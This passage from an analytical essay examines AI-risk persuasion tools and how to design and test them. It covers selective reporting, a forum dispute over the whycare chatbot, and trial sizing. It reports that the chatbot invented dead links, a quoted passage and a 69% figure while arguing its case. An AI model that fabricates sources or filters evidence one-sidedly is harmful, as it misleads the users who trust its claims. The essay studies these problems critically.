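| What the tool does | Does it make reasoning worse? | Is the influence hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an objection with good reasons and real sources | No | No |
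| Keeps asking whether the reader has reconsidered | Possibly, by wearing the reader down | No |
| Uses personal details to frighten the reader | Yes, if the fear goes beyond the evidence | Yes, if the reader doesn't know how it uses them |
| Leaves out objections it can't answer | Yes, if the reader thinks the list is complete | Yes, unless it says so |

### True replies that mislead

Leaving out objections is the most serious of these problems because a tool can do it without a single false statement. *Heads I Win, Tails?*, an essay on selective reporting, illustrates it with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though you don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and tells you truthfully that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If you thought both biases equally likely beforehand, what you should think now depends on how the person decided what to report:

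| The reporter's rule | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Pick three flips in advance and report them, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report any three heads, if there are that many | 59% |
| Report every head and no tails | 6% |

Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. Under the first rule, three heads double the odds three times, to 8 to 1. Under the second rule, you learn only that there were at least three heads in ten flips, which happens almost every time with a coin that favours heads but also 70% of the time with one that favours tails. Under the third rule, the reporter's silence about the other seven flips means they were all tails, which halves the odds seven times, to 1 to 16.

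Four good replies to four objections would look the same to a reader whether the tool's makers had looked for the hardest objections and answered them all, or had dropped the ones they couldn't answer. The reader should be much less impressed by the tool in the second case.

Linear essays filter evidence too, but a menu can hide the filtering because readers do some of the choosing. Suppose only half of the serious objections to a claim have good answers. If a reader picked four at random from the full set, all four would have good answers only about one time in sixteen, so that result would be impressive. If the menu lists only objections with good answers, the reader will get four good answers every time. The reader may feel that they have tested the argument by choosing freely, even though they couldn't have picked an objection that lacked a good answer.

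It also matters whether the persuader ever stops. Yudkowsky (2007), in the discussion of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a clever arguer who makes true but one-sided points for the claim that a particular box contains a diamond. Your confidence should rise with each point and fall sharply when the arguer finishes, because you then know no more points are coming. Readers of a prewritten tool can see where a reply ends, but a chatbot such as whycare always produces another, so its users never learn that it has run out of good ones.

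People who know that a speaker is filtering arguments to present one side *should* give those arguments less weight. So some of the six or seven points of persuasion that the chatbot lost in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study may have been persuasion it shouldn't have had, although people may also have dismissed some good arguments because they disliked the source.

### The argument over whycare

When Samin announced whycare on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, a user called titotal posted part of a conversation in which the chatbot cited a paper. Titotal reported that every link was dead, and that the paper contained neither the 69% figure nor the passage the chatbot had quoted from it. Titotal concluded that Samin had created a "lying propaganda bot".

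Samin accepted that the chatbot makes up links and said that a note at the bottom of the page warns users about this. Samin still thought "propaganda" was the wrong word, because the chatbot doesn't deliberately invent facts that favour its side, and because nearly all conversations are about the arguments, which Samin considered valid and rigorous. Samin then read and quoted from titotal's conversations with the chatbot. In one, the chatbot had said there was no representative survey in which most machine learning experts put the risk above 50%. Samin thought titotal had misrepresented it.

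Another user replied that propaganda doesn't have to contain falsehoods, and that titotal had accused the chatbot of making things up, not Samin of programming it to. This seems right. If manipulation requires intent, an accidental false citation doesn't count, but the reader still ends up with a false belief. The footnote doesn't fully solve the problem, because a made-up figure can influence people who never click the link. Samin's quotations show that the chatbot sometimes gave facts that didn't help its case, which counts against the charge of propaganda. But one user's conversations can't show whether its made-up claims favour one side overall.

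### Would it work for false beliefs?

A third user, Ian Turner, asked whether the method depends on being right or whether someone could use it to convince people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin replied that it depends on being right, because the conversations are about what is true. But Samin keeps the prompt private out of concern that someone could change it to argue for anything. If that concern is justified, the method works at least partly for false beliefs too.

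Other evidence also suggests that the same instructions would work for false beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 60 policies, chosen because an AI had argued for them successfully in Hackenburg's experiments, included 27 that leaned Conservative and 23 that leaned Labour. These are policies, not false beliefs, but they show that the same instructions clearly work for very different conclusions. Costello's AI did much worse without evidence or reasoning, but that doesn't necessarily mean its conclusions have to be true. Invented evidence can look just like real evidence, and in Hackenburg's experiments the most persuasive chatbots were often the less accurate ones.

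Turner's question works better as a way to compare how often a method convinces people of true and false claims than as a strict standard. Applied strictly, it would make nearly every method of persuasion count as manipulative. People have written persuasive essays for false conclusions for centuries, and few people would call essays manipulative for that reason.

Suppose a chatbot convinces 60% of people when its claim is true and 50% when it is false. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true and then found the chatbot convincing should raise that estimate only to about 55%. If the chatbot convinced only 10% of people when its claim was false, the reader should raise it to about 86%. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) argues more generally that one-sided arguments are still some evidence, because it is usually harder to argue convincingly for something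 false.

Nobody can calculate these rates for the claim that AI threatens humanity, because we don't know whether it is true. But a chatbot's makers could prompt it in the same way to argue for a claim they know is false. If it persuaded people nearly as well, its success with AI risk would be little evidence that its arguments are right. The result would also depend on the users, since someone who checks the sources is harder to fool than someone who skims.

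### Does answering people respect their judgement?

The best argument for these tools is that they treat readers as people who have reasons. A slogan is the same for everyone, and campaigners often choose it because it tests well, so a campaigner who cares only about extinction might talk about jobs. The political theorist Keith Dowding would exclude this from ideal democratic persuasion because it appeals to a reason the campaigner doesn't hold. A branching tool can instead ask why the reader disagrees and explain why that reason doesn't convince its makers. The reader can examine the explanation and reject it, so the tool is much closer than a slogan to Susser and colleagues' idea of persuasion.

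One reply is that asking for people's reasons also reveals how to influence them. A salesperson who asks about your worries may want to address them, or may want to know which one to press. The question is the same either way, so whether the tool is manipulative depends on how it uses the answer. Responding to an engineer's doubt about kill switches with a relevant test result respects their judgement, but choosing an argument because engineers are unlikely to spot its flaw does not.

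Another objection is that the respect only goes one way. When two people argue, either might change their mind, but whycare won't conclude that its user is right and AI is safe. When one user made a comparison to Russian roulette, it wouldn't even concede that one chamber was empty. This objection applies less to Trötzmüller and Gates's guide, which they published partly to get readers' feedback. It also applies to slogans and essays, though they don't give the impression of listening.

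That impression also weakens the comparison with slogans. People recognise a slogan as an attempt to persuade, so they know to be on their guard, whereas a menu of objections looks more like a fair survey of the debate. Offering readers a menu that is fair is far more respectful than giving them a slogan. But if the menu's makers have removed the objections they couldn't answer, readers may trust it more than they would trust a slogan, with less reason to do so.

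## How should such a tool be built and tested?

The experiments so far favour short, checked answers to specific objections, written with help from people who hold those objections. They don't show whether a tool built this way would change more minds than an essay about AI risk. Testing that would require a trial with thousands of participants.

### Collecting and wording the objections

Makers should begin by interviewing sceptics, because prepared answers seem to work well only when they fit people's reasons. If one in twenty of the intended readers holds an objection, there is a 68% chance of hearing it in 22 interviews and a 99% chance in 97. If one in a hundred holds it, the chance is 20% with 22 interviews and 62% with 97. These figures are right only if the interviewees resemble the readers and mention every objection they have.

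The 22 sceptics in Trötzmüller's interviews came from online effective altruism groups, and about 90% had already spent at least ten hours on AI safety, so they didn't resemble general readers. The write-up also gives no count of how often each argument came up. A catalogue of arguments can omit those counts, but the makers of a menu need them to decide which answers to write first.

Readers should recognise their own view in the menu. Trötzmüller mostly quoted people directly and sometimes asked them to approve a summary of a long answer. Costello and colleagues asked people whether the AI had summarised their conspiracy belief accurately, and 5.6% of those who followed the standard procedure in the first experiment said it hadn't. A tool that accepts typed objections could ask the same question before replying. The whycare user who thought one chamber of the gun was empty could then have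 corrected the chatbot at the start.

PauseAI introduces an objection with "Skeptics claim", followed by a general statement that AI is progressing more slowly than some people predict. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, a translator, had a more specific reason for doubt. People had predicted for decades that machines would replace translators, but the translator still had to fix the machines' errors. A menu could word this objection as "They've said for decades that AI would take my job, and I still correct its mistakes." From that wording, the writer can also see that a reply about rapid progress in other fields would miss the point.

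Some audiences may need their own versions of the answers. According to Field, the machine learning researchers Gates interviewed preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical material. They are more likely to read the technical material, though they may not find it more persuasive.

### Writing the answers

The tool should label each objection as an error, a forecast or a value judgement, because the research on refutation texts supports flat corrections only for errors. PauseAI's reply that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point", for example, presents a forecast as a fact. A reply to a value judgement can only explain what follows from that judgement. For example, someone who puts present harms first may still want outside experts to test AI systems.

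The tool's makers should concede whatever is right about the objection. Many sceptics doubt that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become far more capable than people. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, partly agrees. He told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. The makers can therefore call the doubt reasonable and then explain how much of the case for AI risk holds without rapid self-improvement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's argument, for instance, requires only millions of roughly human-level systems. If the makers have no good reply to an objection, they should list it anyway and say so, because leaving it out would give readers a selective view of the evidence.

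Answers can also be short. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to be brief, it mainly cut the friendly remarks, kept most of its factual rebuttal, and was not detectably less persuasive.

The tool could include a button marked "I still disagree" that lets unconvinced readers leave easily, with a box where they can explain why. The makers could use these explanations to decide which objections to add next.

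Makers should test every answer before publishing it, since perhaps one refutation text in five does worse than a plain text. If 500 sceptics each rated four of the forty answers in the hypothetical tool, every answer would get 50 ratings. The share of sceptics who found an answer weak would be accurate only to within about 14 percentage points, but enough to identify the worst answers.

### How many readers find all their objections?

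Suppose a menu holds 80% of the objections people have. A reader with three independent objections would find all of them about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and a reader with five would find all of them about a third of the time. The menu would have to hold about 93% of objections for 80% of readers with three objections to find all of theirs.

Covering those last objections takes many answers because each objection is rare. If each one accounts for 0.5% of the objections people have, raising coverage from 80% to 93% takes 26 more answers. A longer menu is also harder to search. At 80% coverage, if readers spot a listed objection only 90% of the time, the chance that a reader with three objections finds all of them falls from 51% to 37%.

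Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption, because people who hold one common objection often hold others. In the extreme case where each reader finds either all three answers or none, 80% of readers would find all three. Some readers also need only the answer that addresses their crux. The coverage problem is worst for people like the reader who trusted four overlapping safeguards, because one missing answer can leave their estimate unchanged.

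### Menu, matched text or generated answers?

Readers could type their objection instead of choosing one from a menu. The software could then find the closest prewritten answer, or a language model could write a new one.

| | Menu | Typed objection, prewritten answer | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Listed objections, if the reader spots them | The same objections, with no need to search | Almost any objection |
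| Accuracy | Editors check every answer | Editors check every answer, but the software may pick the wrong one | Varies by model, and may include invented sources |
| Cost of checking | Once per answer, then at each review | The same, plus a sample of the matches | A sample of replies for as long as the tool runs |

Checking a sample of a chatbot's replies would miss most of its mistakes. Suppose a thousand people each get four replies, and 5% of the replies contain a serious error. If editors read 80 of the 4,000 replies, which is twice the number of prewritten answers, they would find about four of the 200 errors.

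When a tool matches a reader's objection to the wrong prewritten answer, the reader may think it is dodging the question. Menus avoid this problem because readers can see that their objection isn't listed. Restating the objection and asking "Is this what you mean?" would catch many wrong matches.

The best compromise is probably to generate an answer only when no prewritten one fits, as AISafety.info's chatbot does, and to label it as unchecked. Editors could read the unmatched objections every month and write answers to the most common ones, which would reduce the share of unchecked text.

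### Keeping answers up to date

Objections about what AI can't do go out of date fastest. In one of the interviews behind the 2023 guide, a sceptic told Trötzmüller that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. The sceptic said that an AI trained on one task gets better at that task but doesn't "take the reins and make itself better at the other things". Another sceptic asked why anyone would give an AI access to its own code.

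Companies now have a reason to do this because it speeds up their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

The sceptic's forecast, that self-improvement won't quickly produce something vastly smarter than people, is still open. A revised answer could therefore read:

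> This was a fair description of AI in 2022, but AI now helps build better AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Nobody knows whether this will cause a sudden jump in ability, and Toby Ord, author of a book about existential risk, thinks it probably won't. Last checked: December 2026. Next check: March 2027, or sooner if an AI develops its own successor without supervision.

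This version acknowledges that the sceptic was right at the time, and separates the observation that has changed from the forecast that hasn't. It also names a system and a month, so its main fact will still be true in 2030. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an online page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a Pokémon game, which will stay true because it names the model. The page also says that "current" models struggle to read analogue clocks, which could become false as models improve.

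AISafety.info's *What can't AI do yet?* lists things people once thought impossible for AI, such as speaking fluent English and inventing interesting mathematical concepts, and warns readers not to expect any new list of limits to last. Claims made by people worried about AI also go out of date. A tool that still used Russell's cancer example without mentioning that GPT-4o refused the tumour plan would give readers an outdated picture of AI. Editors who updated only the sceptics' claims would again be filtering evidence.

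Someone has to do this work for as long as the tool is online. If each answer has a 10% chance of going out of date every three months, about 14 of the forty will be out of date after a year without maintenance. When Arkose, which had hosted the 2023 guide, ran out of funding, it expected its public resources to stay online but be updated less often. A tool could automatically put a warning on any answer that has passed its review date.

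### A trial with four formats

A fair trial would give every format the same checked facts and about the same number of words. Everyone could read an 800-word summary of the five steps, followed by about 1,200 words in one of four formats:

- **Essay:** more evidence for the five steps, with no objections
- **All objections listed:** twelve common objections with a 100-word reply to each
- **Chosen objections:** 300-word replies to four objections that the reader picks from the same twelve
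- **Tailored dialogue:** four AI replies of about 300 words each, which respond to the reader's own reasons but use only facts from the checked answers

Each format can give readers the same amount of information, but the content will differ because a reader who picks four objections gets more detail about fewer objections. To check that the amounts match, researchers could count the factual claims in each format, as Costello and colleagues did by having a language model extract them from the AI's messages. Every group should also see the same statement of who made the material and what they want readers to believe, because disclosure alone can halve a chatbot's effect.

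The essay and the list differ mainly in whether they answer objections. But the list and the chosen objections differ in both choice and reply length, and the dialogue adds both tailoring and turn-taking. Adding a group given four replies at random and another given a single tailored message would help separate these effects. If the budget allows only one extra group, it should be a control group that reads about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues made their control group a little over half the size of the others, which keeps the cost down.

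Half of the participants should be sceptical at the start, perhaps putting the risk below 5%, and half concerned, perhaps putting it above 20%. A format that raises sceptics' estimates by three points and concerned readers' by ten would look successful on average but widen the gap between the two groups.

### What to measure

Researchers should ask people how likely they think the risk is before reading, immediately afterwards, and one and three months later. They should report the change in both odds and percentage points.

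To measure understanding, researchers could ask sceptics to write the best case for worrying about AI risk, and concerned readers to write the best case against. Graders who hold the view being described, and who don't know which format each writer saw, would then judge whether the summary states their view fairly.

A test of factual accuracy needs some false statements that overstate the danger of AI and some that understate it. Suppose it has six true statements and six false ones, and half of each group make AI sound dangerous while the other half make it sound safe. Someone who believes every alarming statement and rejects every reassuring one would get six right, no better than guessing. A format that only made people more worried therefore couldn't raise their scores.

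Researchers should also ask people how manipulated they felt. A low score doesn't prove that the tool is fair, because hiding a chatbot's instructions can lower the score. A format that feels fair but lowers factual accuracy would be more worrying than one that irritates people but leaves them better informed.

Any questions about personality should come before the reading. Costello and colleagues found that the first conspiracy dialogues had a larger effect on people who scored higher for open-minded thinking, by about 3.7 points per standard deviation. But they answered the personality questions about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded.

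### How many people would it need?

With about 350 people per group, Costello and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference between a conversation and a single message. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. They estimated the actual difference at 2.8 points, which would take about 950 people per group to detect with the same probability (350 × (4.6 ÷ 2.8)²).

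Follow-up surveys need far more people because the difference between formats shrinks as the effects fade. The table is based on an assumed dropout rate of one fifth before the last survey.

| Share of the 2.8-point difference left | Difference at follow-up | People per group at follow-up | Recruits for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.8 points | 950 | 4,750 |
| 60% | 1.7 points | 2,600 | 13,000 |
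| 40%, as in Hackenburg's one-month survey | 1.1 points | 5,900 | 29,500 |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- People's answers vary as much as they did in the conspiracy study, where the standard deviation was about 22 points after adjusting for people's first answers. Nobody knows whether that holds for AI risk, so a pilot should measure it.
- The true difference is 2.8 points. The study's interval ran from about zero to 5.7. If the true figure is 1.5, even the immediate test needs about 3,300 people per group.
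- The researchers make one comparison at the usual 5% threshold. Three comparisons with a suitably stricter threshold would need about a third more people.
- Sceptical and concerned readers count together. A group of 950 contains only 475 sceptics, enough to detect a difference of about four points among sceptics alone.

The difference could be even harder to detect in the three-month survey. If it shrinks to 40% of its size each month, it will be below 0.2 points by then, too small for any affordable trial to detect. If the fading slows after the first month, the 1.1-point figure may still be about right.

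Screening increases the number of people a trial must recruit. Of the 2,082 people who entered Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 903 were included in the analysis. Many of the others were on mobile phones or didn't describe a conspiracy theory. If an AI risk trial lost people at the same rate, it would have to recruit about 11,000 to get the 4,750 in the table's first row.

Even the largest version is possible, since Hackenburg's team tested almost 77,000 people. But the test could use fewer people if it asked each person several questions about the risk and averaged the answers. If that cut the standard deviation from 22 points to 15, each group would need under 3,000 people instead of 5,900.

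A trial with 950 people per group would still be useful. If 760 in each group answered after three months and the formats performed equally well, the 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about 2.2 points either way. That would rule out a large lasting advantage for dialogue but not an advantage of one point.

None of this would show how AI researchers react to the tool. Only 2.3% of the machine learning professionals Arkose invited to a call responded. At that rate, filling one group of 950 would take about 41,000 emails. A short paid survey might get a higher response rate, but a trial of this size will probably have to recruit from the general public.

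Paid participants also keep reading when ordinary visitors would leave, so makers should run a second, simpler test on a live website. They could send each visitor at random to the essay or the menu and record how many reach the end. If 20% finish one and 30% finish the other, about 300 visitors per format would be enough to detect the difference. AISafety.info had about 15,000 visitors a month in 2023, and a site with that much traffic could get enough visitors in a couple of days.
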